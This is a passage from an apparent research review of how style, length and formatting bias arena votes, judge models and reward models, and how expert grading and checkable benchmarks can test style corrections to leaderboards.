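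| Method | Verbosity counts 20% | Verbosity counts 40% | Verbosity counts 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | **5.2** | 10.4 | 15.6 |
| Length-controlled | 8.8 | 9.1 | **9.4** |
| Length-normalized | 5.9 | **8.2** | 10.4 |
| Length-balanced | 35.6 | 30.5 | 25.3 |

Each weighting has a different winner. The weights are arbitrary because one column is a relative variation and the other is in points of win rate. The tests provide no basis for choosing better weights, so the choice has to depend on how people will use the score. A developer comparing drafts of one model has no reason to truncate answers and can ignore that column, but a public leaderboard that accepts outside submissions has to take it into account.

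Dubois and colleagues chose the length-controlled method, although the length-normalized one resisted truncation better.

### The same content in a different format

Restyling experiments try to avoid the problem with verbosity prompts by keeping the content fixed. For *Judging the Judges*, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions on mathematics, coding, general knowledge, instruction following and creative writing. It wrote each answer once in markdown, the markup for headers, bold text and lists, and once in plain prose. Five judge models compared the two versions in both orders, and people compared 30 of the pairs.

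On those 30 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 3.3 70B 73% and GPT-4o 53%. The two human annotators, one of whom was the study's author, chose markdown 63% and 50% of the time, or 57% together. The author excluded a third annotator who had picked "Response 1" for every pair.

The evidence is too thin to support the study's conclusion that the four models' preference is a bias and not a response to better readability. The 95% confidence interval for the human figure runs from about 44% to 70%, which is compatible with anything from a slight dislike of markdown to a strong liking for it. The interval accounts for the small number of verdicts, but not for the chance that these two people are unusual.

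Thirty pairs are enough to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved differently from these two readers, but far too few to measure how much formatting influences voters, because the likely effects are small. In the French arena, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with a win rate only about three to five percentage points higher in an even match. A test needs about 780 independent votes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 55% from an even split.

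A high rate of choosing markdown also doesn't mean a strong preference for it. The two annotators agreed on 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce, so the choice was probably close for them. A judge model that detects a slight advantage every time would choose markdown in nearly every pair, while people who notice it only occasionally would choose markdown about half the time. The models' preference for markdown was strongest on mathematics, coding and factual questions and weakest on creative writing. The author concedes that judges may be responding to a real gain in readability on technical questions.

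The paper also doesn't describe any check that the two versions said the same thing, which matters because language models don't reliably make only the requested change. In the same dataset, 16 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 50 "expanded" answers were shorter than the originals.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) address part of this problem in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by rewriting twice. A model asked to turn a paragraph into a list may also fix an awkward sentence, and comparing the list with the original paragraph would then credit the list format with that fix. So they had GPT-4o rewrite the answer as a list, then rewrite the list back into prose, and compared the two rewrites. Both had been through the rewriter, so its incidental improvements should largely cancel.

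They did this for 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and collected three human judgments on each pair. Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 15% of the list pairs. According to the paper, models chose the list version 89.5% of the time. If that figure is the reward models' average, the human majority must have chosen the list in at least about 74% of pairs, since the two rates can't differ by more than the rate of disagreement. A majority of three exaggerates individual preferences. If each person independently chose the list two-thirds of the time, the majority would choose it 74% of the time.

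So people probably like lists even when the content is meant to be the same, and the preference may be stronger than the 57% for markdown suggests. *From Lists to Emojis*, by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, also reports that human evaluators strongly favor lists, links, bold text and emojis. But these figures shouldn't be applied to Arena's voters, because Bharadwaj and colleagues used only single-sentence English questions, and their raters compared two versions of one answer that differed noticeably in little but layout.

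Length is harder to vary on its own than layout. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer says that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The wordy version also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, so a reader may prefer it for that advice rather than for its length.

### A randomized trial with voters

In 2024, Arena's researchers hoped to run randomized trials of style, but *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) still described Arena's analysis as observational. On 30 September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues proposed a similar experiment, in which arenas would randomly vary the formatting of otherwise identical content. No arena appears to have published one. The closest experiments with people measure other outcomes. For example, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) varied how confident and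 detailed an AI answer was, and asked participants how strongly they believed a claim before and after reading the answer.

In a live arena trial, two models could answer a visitor's prompt as usual. The site would prepare a formatted and a plain version of one answer and randomly choose which one to show. The visitor would then vote without knowing about the random choice.

Before the draw, the site checks that the two versions have the same content. A program can strip the markup for bold text and headers without changing a word. Turning a list into prose takes some rewriting, so a reader who doesn't know the purpose of the trial should look for claims that one version adds or omits. The site has to discard failed pairs before the draw, because discarding only bad plain versions afterwards would make the two groups of votes no longer comparable.

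The trial then estimates

effect of formatting = P(answer wins | formatted version shown) − P(answer wins | plain version shown)

The draw doesn't depend on correctness, completeness or the strength of the opponent, so these are the same on average in both groups, and any difference beyond chance is due to the formatting. The trial would need about 3,100 votes, a tiny fraction of what Arena has collected, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55%.

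Evaluators could use the result to check a style coefficient. Suppose formatting raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 52.5%, which is 0.10 in log-odds, but the regression subtracts 0.24 for the same amount of formatting. More than half of the correction would then come from something that tends to accompany formatting, such as better organization or more complete answers.

Zilinskas and colleagues also propose a way to test why bold text had a much weaker link with winning in longer conversations. One explanation is that visual cues matter less once a voter has seen how each model handles follow-up questions. If so, adding or removing formatting at random should change votes more after one turn than after several. They suggest recording voters' scrolling and reading time too, with consent, to see whether formatting guides attention. Only about 11% of the French battles had more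 than one turn, so collecting 3,100 multi-turn votes would take more than 27,000 battles.

A trial like this would show how much formatting changes votes, but not whether the formatted answers deserve the extra votes. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply what they had learned and reduced their reported mental effort. Those studies used teaching materials, not chatbot answers, but voters may also prefer answers with headings because they are easier to use. The trial would give the same result if voters merely found those answers more attractive.

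A finding of no effect would be easier to act on. If a large trial showed that formatting hardly changed votes, something else about the answers would have to explain the link between formatting and winning in ordinary battles, and Arena would have little reason to keep correcting scores for formatting.

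## Correctness graded by experts

Judging whether an answer deserved its votes requires examining its content. *Expert-graded correctness* is a qualified person's judgment of whether an answer's statements are true and whether it includes what the question requires. Comparing corrected scores with these judgments directly tests whether the scores measure substance.

*Expert preference* is an expert's choice of the better answer. It can differ from the same expert's correctness grade, because an accountant may like a well-formatted spreadsheet as much as anyone else does. Replacing Arena's visitors with professionals therefore adds subject knowledge but does not necessarily remove the preference for polish.

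### What professionals prefer

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected expert preferences on realistic work. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own jobs. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabeled work by AI models with a human professional's. These graders judged correctness, but often also structure, style, format and aesthetics.

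Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the human's or better. It stood out for aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. Someone who read the overall result as a ranking by correctness might have picked a less accurate model.

The graders' concern with appearance was often reasonable. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained black squares, which a client would mind. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its layouts and facts and avoid wordiness, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. We can't tell how much of that gain came from formatting, because the instructions also covered accuracy and wordiness. GDPval is good evidence of what professionals prefer after a careful look, but it doesn't isolate correctness.

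### Factual errors against brevity and bad grammar

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how judges weigh factual errors against other flaws. They had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Six answers were about 100 words long: one correct, one with a minor factual error, one with several minor errors, one with several major errors, one with spelling mistakes and one with grammatical mistakes. The other six followed the same pattern in about 50 words each. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. The researchers checked every answer by hand and added flaws where GPT-4 had failed to include them.

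Pairing all the answers in both orders gave 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Claude-1 and 377 crowd workers judged them, and 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji call these 20 people experts, though they were not specialists in the subjects. Wu and Aji then computed Elo ratings from the verdicts, using the same 400-point scale as Arena.

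The table shows how many rating points each flaw cost on average, calculated from the published ratings:

| Flaw | Crowd workers | Educated readers | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the length | 93 | 154 | 316 | 259 |
| Several major factual errors | 50 | 234 | 504 | 306 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 63 | 114 | 613 | 403 |

Crowd workers penalized brevity almost twice as much as major factual errors. Their ratings imply that a short correct answer would beat a long one full of major errors only 42% of the time, compared with 69% for the educated readers. Both judge models penalized major errors heavily but bad grammar even more. Only the educated readers penalized major errors more than brevity or bad grammar, and they still penalized brevity two-thirds as much as major errors.

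Some of the penalty for brevity may be fair, since 50 words leave less room for advice. The educated readers' ratings come from only 200 comparisons, so a gap of a few dozen points means little.

In a second round, Wu and Aji asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. The educated readers rated short correct answers 140 points lower on accuracy than long correct ones. They also rated the short correct answers (1,040) below long answers with one minor error (1,090), whereas GPT-4 rated the short correct answers higher. Asking people to judge accuracy separately evidently doesn't stop them from rewarding length.

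### Errors in a confident voice

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a similar problem with confident wording. They gave language models a hidden instruction to sound either cautious or authoritative while summarizing news, describing products and answering how-to questions. Crowd workers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error:

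| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers (2.2%), where the researchers found the most (24.6%). The researchers acknowledge that they weren't an independent panel, but the gap is too large to dismiss as a difference in strictness.

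The workers were told to consult Wikipedia or Google, but they probably had little time for it. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, which they checked for seven kinds of error. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes.

Confident wording may win many votes, and Arena's original style control does not correct for it. In the same experiment, the correlation between how assertive an answer seemed and its overall quality score was 0.68.

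Hosking and colleagues also found that workers' general impression of an answer affected their fact-checking. The researchers sometimes showed workers an answer that belonged to a different question. Workers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though its statements were just as true.

### A procedure for grading correctness

A grader who sees one statement at a time has less chance to be swayed by the whole answer. One workable procedure has five steps:

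1. Before seeing any model's answer, a specialist lists the points that a correct answer to the prompt must contain.
2. An assistant removes the models' names, splits each answer into separate claims and writes each claim as a plain sentence.
3. Two specialists, working independently and with reference works open, mark each claim as true, false or unverifiable. They also mark which required points the answer covers.
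4. A third specialist settles the disagreements.
5. A rule fixed in advance turns the marks into a verdict on which answer is more correct, or a tie.

The rule in the last step can bring length bias back. Suppose one answer makes four claims, all true, and another makes twelve, of which eleven are true. Counting true claims favors the long answer, while counting errors favors the short one. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. A better rule gives credit for the required points, deducts credit for false claims according to their seriousness, and gives nothing for additional true claims, so that adding unneeded facts can't raise the score.

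Removing the models' names isn't enough to hide which model wrote an answer. Patwardhan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. They left the style alone to preserve the work as delivered, so graders may have guessed which model they were reading. Splitting answers into plain sentences removes most of these clues, along with bold text and lists.

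Some answers can't be split up this way. A proof can fail even when every line is true, because one line doesn't follow from the line before. The specialist then needs to read both answers in full, rewritten in a common format. As in the proposed arena trial, someone else has to check that the rewriting didn't add, omit or correct anything.

### Physicians' rubrics and the return of length

The best-known tests of this kind are in medicine. OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who have practiced in 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, says that most of the conversations are synthetic and that physicians wrote a separate *rubric*, or list of criteria, for each one.

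A HealthBench score measures completeness, communication, instruction following and context awareness as well as correctness. Physicians wrote the criteria, but GPT-4.1 applies them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another.

A longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. The median answer grew from 506 to 1,905 characters for one model and from 824 to 2,519 for the other, and both models' scores rose with length. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of judge models in medicine, compared answers to the same question under the same judge and controlled for which model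 wrote them. On one set of questions, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher.

HealthBench Professional, a successor with 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, includes a length adjustment. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model from the South Korean company NAVER, gives the formula:

adjusted score = *s* − *c*(ℓ − 2,000)

Here *s* is the rubric score as a fraction of 1, ℓ is the answer's length in characters and *c* is 0.0000294. On a scale of 0 to 100, each 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000 cost 2.94 points. NAVER also applied a version of the adjustment to HealthBench Hard, a more difficult set, with a charge of 7.84 points per 1,000 characters. Its results, raw → adjusted, with GPT-5-mini as the grader, were:

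| Model | HealthBench Professional | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.9 → 57.8 | 38.3 → 32.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 → 59.1 | 38.6 → 41.2 |
| KMed-31B | 50.2 → 43.1 | 41.9 → 25.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.9 → 34.2 | 23.0 → 18.5 |

On HealthBench Professional, the length adjustment moved Claude Opus 5 from ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol to behind it. On HealthBench Hard, it moved KMed-31B from first place to third. As with style control, the ranking depends on the coefficient. The adjustments imply that Claude Opus 5's answers on HealthBench Professional were about 2,350 characters longer than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so Claude would have stayed ahead with any penalty below about 2.4 points per 1,000 characters.

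A length-adjusted rubric score is a poor criterion for a length-corrected preference score, because the comparison would involve a shared correction.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) argues that such an adjustment may be unnecessary. Within a single question, longer answers tended to score higher, and the typical rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74 for each of six judge models. But three sets of answers averaging about 230 characters and three averaging about 520 had almost the same mean scores, 0.875 and 0.868. The paper concludes that judges with a rubric give credit for the criteria an answer covers, not for its length, which only correlates with coverage.

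This plausibly explains the correlation within questions, but the comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence because one model wrote all the short sets and another wrote all the long ones. If the second model's answers were slightly worse, a bonus for length could have raised its scores to match the first model's.

A penalty for length can also be too strong. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical system tested on HealthBench Professional, reports a mean rubric score of 0.47 for answers under 2,000 characters, 0.68 for those of 2,000 to 3,000, and 0.71 for those of 4,000 to 5,000. The shortest answers left out things the rubrics asked for. These figures come from one system, and the length of its answers varies with the question, but a clinician would object to an omitted drug interaction even in a concise answer.

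Limiting the rubric to points the user needs removes most of the advantage of longer answers, because an answer that covers them all can't raise its score by continuing. Experts will sometimes disagree about which points are necessary, but if they agree on the list before seeing the answers, they at least can't adjust it to fit a favorite.

### Grading only the discordant pairs

Expert time is expensive, so experts should grade *discordant pairs*, which are pairs of models that the raw and corrected rankings put in opposite orders. If both rankings put model A above model B, the experts' verdict will either support both rankings or count against both, so it can't help us choose between them.

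There may be few such pairs. Among the six models in the 2024 style-control table, the correction reversed the overall order of only two of the 15 pairs, by moving Claude 3 Opus past GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini. Six other pairs had been tied in the raw ranking, and seven kept the same order. A team that graded all 15 pairs equally would have spent almost half its budget on those seven.

For each pair of models that the raw and corrected rankings order differently, the team randomly samples factual questions that users asked in the arena, collects an answer from each model and has specialists grade both for correctness. It then counts how often the more correct answer came from the model that the corrected ranking prefers. A rate above 50% supports the correction, and a lower rate supports the raw ranking.

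The number of answer pairs required depends on how small a difference the team wants to detect. For a true rate of 55%, it is the same 780 or so as in the markdown test:

n = (1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a larger difference takes far fewer pairs, about 195 for a true rate of 60% and about 85 for 65%.

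The 780 pairs must be decisive. If both answers are fully correct on 40% of the prompts, the team has to grade about 1,300 pairs to get 780 decisive ones, so easy questions waste money. The verdicts must also be independent. In GDPval, each model had three attempts at each of 220 tasks, and three people graded each attempt. The resulting 1,980 comparisons per model carry less information than comparisons on 1,980 separate tasks would, because a task that suits a model is likely to suit it on all three attempts.

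The team can divide the 780 among several discordant pairs, which tests the correction as a whole but not each change of order. The pairs should not all include the same model. Claude 3 Opus appears in both reversed pairs in the 2024 example, so a test on those two would mostly show whether the correction was right about that model. This design also cannot show how good either ranking is overall, because both could be wrong about the pairs it leaves out.

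### Disagreement between graders

Professionals often disagree when they grade the same work. In GDPval, two graders agreed 70.8% of the time, on a measure that counts a tie against a win as half an agreement. Coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. When other professionals reviewed cases that GPT-5 had lost to the human, about 23% of their ratings put GPT-5's work ahead.

If the disagreements are random, they make a real difference look smaller but don't reverse it. If every pair has a more correct answer and graders err independently at the same rate, 70.8% agreement means that each grader is right about 82% of the time, and a true rate of 55% shows up as 53.2%. Detecting the difference then takes 1/(2 × 0.708 − 1), or 2.4, times as many pairs, about 1,880 instead of 780.

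Having two people grade every pair, with a third for disagreements, would reduce the number of pairs needed to about 1,130 but take nearly 2,600 gradings in all. When prompts are plentiful, it is cheaper to have one person grade each of 1,880 pairs and a second person grade a random sample of them to measure agreement.

Adding graders doesn't remove a bias they share, such as the educated readers' belief that short correct answers were less accurate. A team can test for such a bias by including some answers twice, once as written and once padded with repetition, and sending the two versions to different graders. If the padded versions get better marks, the procedure still rewards length.

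### What it costs

Patwardhan and colleagues recorded an average of 109 minutes for a professional to review a piece of work, at a cost of $86. That is about $47 an hour, based on median wages for each occupation, and they note that experienced people probably cost more. Wu and Aji's educated readers took about two minutes per comparison. The table prices both at $47 an hour, together with an assumed 15 minutes for checking the claims in two ordinary chatbot answers:

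| Time per pair | 780 pairs | 1,880 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes (Wu and Aji) | $1,200 | $3,000 |
| 15 minutes (assumed) | $9,200 | $22,000 |
| 109 minutes (Patwardhan and colleagues) | $67,000 | $162,000 |

These figures exclude the cost of recruitment, writing the lists of required points and splitting answers into claims. Paying for only two minutes is probably a false economy, since nobody can check many facts in that time. At the 15-minute price, testing one correction would cost very little for a company that trains chatbots, but testing every new version might be too expensive for a university group.

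Judge models are a cheaper substitute for expert graders. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human professionals 65.7% of the time, only about five points less than the professionals agreed with one another. But the grader is based on GPT-5, and it agreed with them less on work by OpenAI's more capable models, possibly because models tend to favor their own output. Using it alone would bring back the kind of bias that expert grades are meant to avoid, though a small set of expert grades can be used to adjust a large set of automated ones. For some questions, a program can check the answer, so no grader is needed.

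### Clarity and tone

Correctness is only part of what people want from a chatbot. Wu and Aji give the example of a detailed, complicated explanation of black holes for an eight-year-old, which may be accurate but useless to the child. A letter of condolence has hardly any claims to grade. Wu and Aji left out creative writing because people's judgments of it are so subjective, and a test of correctness has to largely leave it out too.

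Expert grades are more useful for exposing a bad correction than for confirming a good one. If a correction repeatedly promotes models whose answers contain more errors and omit more of what users need, it has a serious fault on factual questions, even if those models' answers are pleasantly worded elsewhere. If the promoted and demoted models are equally correct, the grades can't show whether voters preferred the demoted ones for their clarity or for their polish.

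Asking the same specialists to grade clarity as well wouldn't solve this. A cardiologist already understands the subject, so they may find a dense paragraph on heart failure clear even if the patient who asked the question can't follow it.

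## Tasks with checkable answers

For some prompts, a program can grade the answer by comparing it with a known solution or by running it to see whether it works. Examples include multiple-choice science questions, competition problems with numerical answers, and programming tasks with unit tests (small programs that check the output). Such a prompt can serve as an *anchor*, a criterion whose result doesn't depend on anyone's preference, so a wrong answer fails however long or well formatted it is.

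A program can also check thousands of answers for little more than the cost of generating them, whereas each professional review in GDPval cost about $86. People still influence the result, because they choose the questions and decide which answer formats to accept.

### Three uses of an anchor

A *ranking comparison* correlates models' preference scores with their benchmark scores before and after the correction. It tests whether the models that the correction moves up the ranking are more capable than those it moves down.

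A *paired-answer test* gives voters, a judge model or a reward model a correct and an incorrect answer to the same prompt and records which one they prefer. It tests whether style leads them to choose wrong answers, so it has to include pairs in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style.

A *correctness-adjusted regression* is the style regression with an added term for whether each answer is correct. It tests the assumption that the style coefficient doesn't partly reflect voters' preference for correct answers. If adding the term lowers the length coefficient from 0.25 to 0.10, 60% of the original length correction came from voters choosing correct answers that happened to be longer.

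Whether a correction looks necessary can depend on the test design. If voters often choose well-formatted wrong answers but all models format about equally, the model ranking could still closely match a benchmark, and only a paired-answer test would reveal the voters' bias.

### Compar:IA's ranking against seven benchmarks

Zilinskas and colleagues made a direct ranking comparison with the votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. They compared three versions of its ranking with seven benchmarks. One was raw, one was corrected for formatting, and the "fully corrected" one was adjusted for formatting, length and language. They matched models by exact version and left out any benchmark with fewer than ten matches. The figures are Spearman correlations, and the last column gives the change from raw to formatting-corrected with its 95% interval:

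| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting-corrected | Fully corrected | Change (raw to formatting-corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (broad capability) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 | −0.014 (−0.079 to +0.054) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 | −0.011 (−0.063 to +0.035) |
| LiveBench (mixed, often updated) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 | −0.142 (−0.485 to +0.097) |
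| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 | −0.014 (−0.149 to +0.073) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 | −0.049 (−0.367 to +0.209) |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 | −0.036 (−0.314 to +0.199) |

The formatting correction lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, but every interval includes zero. The seven drops are weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because each comparison uses the same two rankings and many models appear in several rows.

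The result doesn't refute the correction, because even a perfect correction might raise these figures very little. In the earlier formula, where votes measure Q + bS, their correlation with substance is 1/√(1 + b²). If the voters' lean *b* is 0.2, that is 0.98, so a perfect correction would raise the correlation with the Epoch index only from 0.717 to about 0.731, well within the interval. With a lean of 0.4, it would raise the correlation to about 0.772, at the interval's upper edge. The data are therefore rough evidence against voters having had a large formatting bias that the correction removed cleanly. They are compatible with a correction that removed a small bias, did nothing useful or did a little harm.

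The raw and formatting-corrected ratings also predict different winners in only 5.3% of the French battles, so most pairs of models can't help us choose between the two sets of ratings. Kendall's correlation avoids this problem. It counts the pairs that two rankings order the same way and subtracts those they order oppositely, so any difference between the raw and corrected figures comes entirely from pairs that the two sets of ratings order differently. Zilinskas and colleagues computed it too, and it didn't change their interpretation.

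The full correction looks worse: it lowered the correlation on six of the seven benchmarks, including by 0.081 on the Epoch index and 0.088 on GPQA Diamond, though all seven intervals again include zero. The exception, Aider Polyglot, has only ten models. We'd expect these drops if length and vocabulary variety carry some information about substance.

The comparison also leaves out the models whose positions changed most on Compar:IA's live leaderboard. GPT-5.3, which rose to first place, and Mistral Medium, which fell to 28th, had no exact match in the Epoch index. If GPT-5.3 is one of the most capable models, including it could have considerably strengthened the case for the correction. Two of the live examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did have matches, with index scores of 154.9 and 140.3. Yet the live leaderboard ranked Flash ten places above Pro before the correction and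 15 places above it afterwards. That counts against the correction, but it is only one pair, and the live leaderboard uses different votes from the research data.

The same team compared the three rankings with LMArena's, which are also based on preferences:

| LMArena ranking | Raw | Formatting-corrected | Change (raw to formatting-corrected) | Fully corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, without style control (49 models) | 0.792 | 0.800 | +0.008 | 0.710 |
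| Overall, with style control (49 models) | 0.768 | 0.808 | +0.040 | 0.735 |
| French, without style control (40 models) | 0.779 | 0.796 | +0.017 | 0.698 |
| French, with style control (40 models) | 0.701 | 0.773 | +0.072 | 0.693 |

The formatting correction raised all four correlations with LMArena's rankings, though the intervals for these changes again include zero. The gains were larger for the style-controlled rankings than for the raw ones, as we would expect if the scores and the rankings were corrected for the same thing. The formatting correction appears to help slightly when validated only against LMArena and to hurt slightly when validated only against the benchmarks, but neither conclusion is secure.

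### Ten chatbots trained from one base model

RSI Arena reports a smaller comparison from October 2026. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and Huang and colleagues evaluated the results on 20 benchmarks and with human votes. Their summary measure, *progress*, is a model's median score over 12 benchmarks, on a scale where the base model is 0 and NVIDIA's own finished version is 100. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.73 before style correction and 0.72 after. With ten models, that is the smallest possible change, equivalent to two neighboring models trading places.

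The individual benchmarks varied much more. The table gives their correlations with the raw human rating:

| Measure | How it is scored | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Judge model rates chat answers | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Judge model rates chat answers | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Known answers | 0.82 |
| Median answer length | Counted in the arena | 0.78 |
| GPQA Diamond | Known answers | 0.77 |
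| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | Known answers | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) | Known answers | −0.30 |

WildBench's 0.95 correlation may be so high because its judge model and the voters both like long, detailed answers, or because both evaluate whole answers to realistic requests, unlike a mathematics contest. The correlation can't separate these explanations. Anyone who chose a criterion by its agreement with votes would choose WildBench over every anchor, including those that voters' tastes can't influence. *Auto-Arena* (2024) found a similar order across nine earlier models. Correlations with Chatbot Arena were 0.86 for Arena-Hard and 0.82 for the length-controlled AlpacaEval, compared with 0.56 for MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 0.37 for GPQA.

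Answer length correlated with the human ratings about as strongly as benchmark progress did, and the correlation was still 0.72 after the correction. The correction may have left some length bias, or the better models may also have written longer answers.

Some low benchmark scores had causes other than weak ability. GPQA Diamond required a final line in a set form, and one model omitted it from 1,504 of 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%. The check ignored ordinary style but was extremely strict about this formatting detail. AIME, in contrast, missed a problem that the votes correctly reflected. The model that Muse Spark 1.3 trained scored 66.7% on AIME, against 21.7% for NVIDIA's version, but finished eighth with voters. It had learned to reason at length, and in 8.6% of its arena answers the hidden reasoning used up the word limit, so the site had to force a final answer.

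The second stage of the study is more informative about progress over time, because the agents received the votes on their own models and trained them for three more days. Changes in benchmark progress and changes in human ratings were unrelated (correlation −0.19). The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash narrowed its style-corrected gap to NVIDIA's version from 207 points to 35, while its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. The longer answers may have contained much more of what people wanted. The correction may also have removed too little of the effect of style when the model's style changed so drastically. We can't separate these explanations with most of the benchmarks, because they check only a final answer.

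### SOS-Bench and what preference tuning improves

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, had already found preference scores and benchmarks moving apart. They introduced SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, all with known answers. They took three small models that had already learned to follow instructions and trained them further on preference data. The table gives the scores before → after, where the judge score is an uncorrected win rate on Arena-Hard:

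| First-stage training data | Judge score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judge scores rose sharply while world knowledge fell each time, so a higher score was evidently a poor sign that a model knew more. The changes in instruction following were all within the margin of error, and only the Magpie model became clearly safer.

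In another experiment, they altered the best model's answers in one way at a time and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the score by 13%, compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and making the tone sarcastic and irritating lowered it by 96%. The comparison is a little unfair, since one wrong fact can leave most of an answer useful while sarcasm affects every sentence. Still, a judge that scored mainly on accuracy should have penalized the false answers more than the short ones.

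The abstract's conclusion that judge preferences "do not correlate" with the concrete measures is stronger than the evidence supports. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard correlated at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, another collection of benchmarks. With eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so these figures can't show whether a relationship exists. Chatbot Arena's human votes correlated more strongly, at 0.65 with LiveBench and 0.68 with HELM. This is consistent with the judge favoring style more than the voters did, but eight models are too few to confirm it.

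Later results weaken part of the criticism. The French votes correlated at about 0.72 with the Epoch index over 38 models. SOS-Bench also used judge models from 2023 and 2024, and when Xu and colleagues tested fifteen judges in 2026, the most capable ones showed no strong preference for elaborate answers. But the finding about training has held up better. In both SOS-Bench and the second stage of RSI Arena, models that learned from preferences did better with voters or judges without improving as much on benchmarks. A correlation of 0.7 across very different chatbots is therefore little help to a developer comparing two versions of one chatbot.

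SOS-Bench used raw judge scores, so it is evidence that they need correcting, not that any particular correction works.

### A correct answer next to a wrong one

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on paired answers in which style and correctness vary separately. In one example, the answers explain Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct answer says that it illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says "entanglement" instead. A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. When the wrong answer included an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, its score rose to 4.66.

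The benchmark has 1,327 such pairs on chat, safety, mathematics and code. GPT-4o produced three versions of each right and wrong answer (concise, detailed, and detailed with markdown), which makes nine combinations per pair. In the three *normal* comparisons, both answers have the same style. The right answer is more elaborate in the three easy comparisons, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in the three hard ones.

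| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

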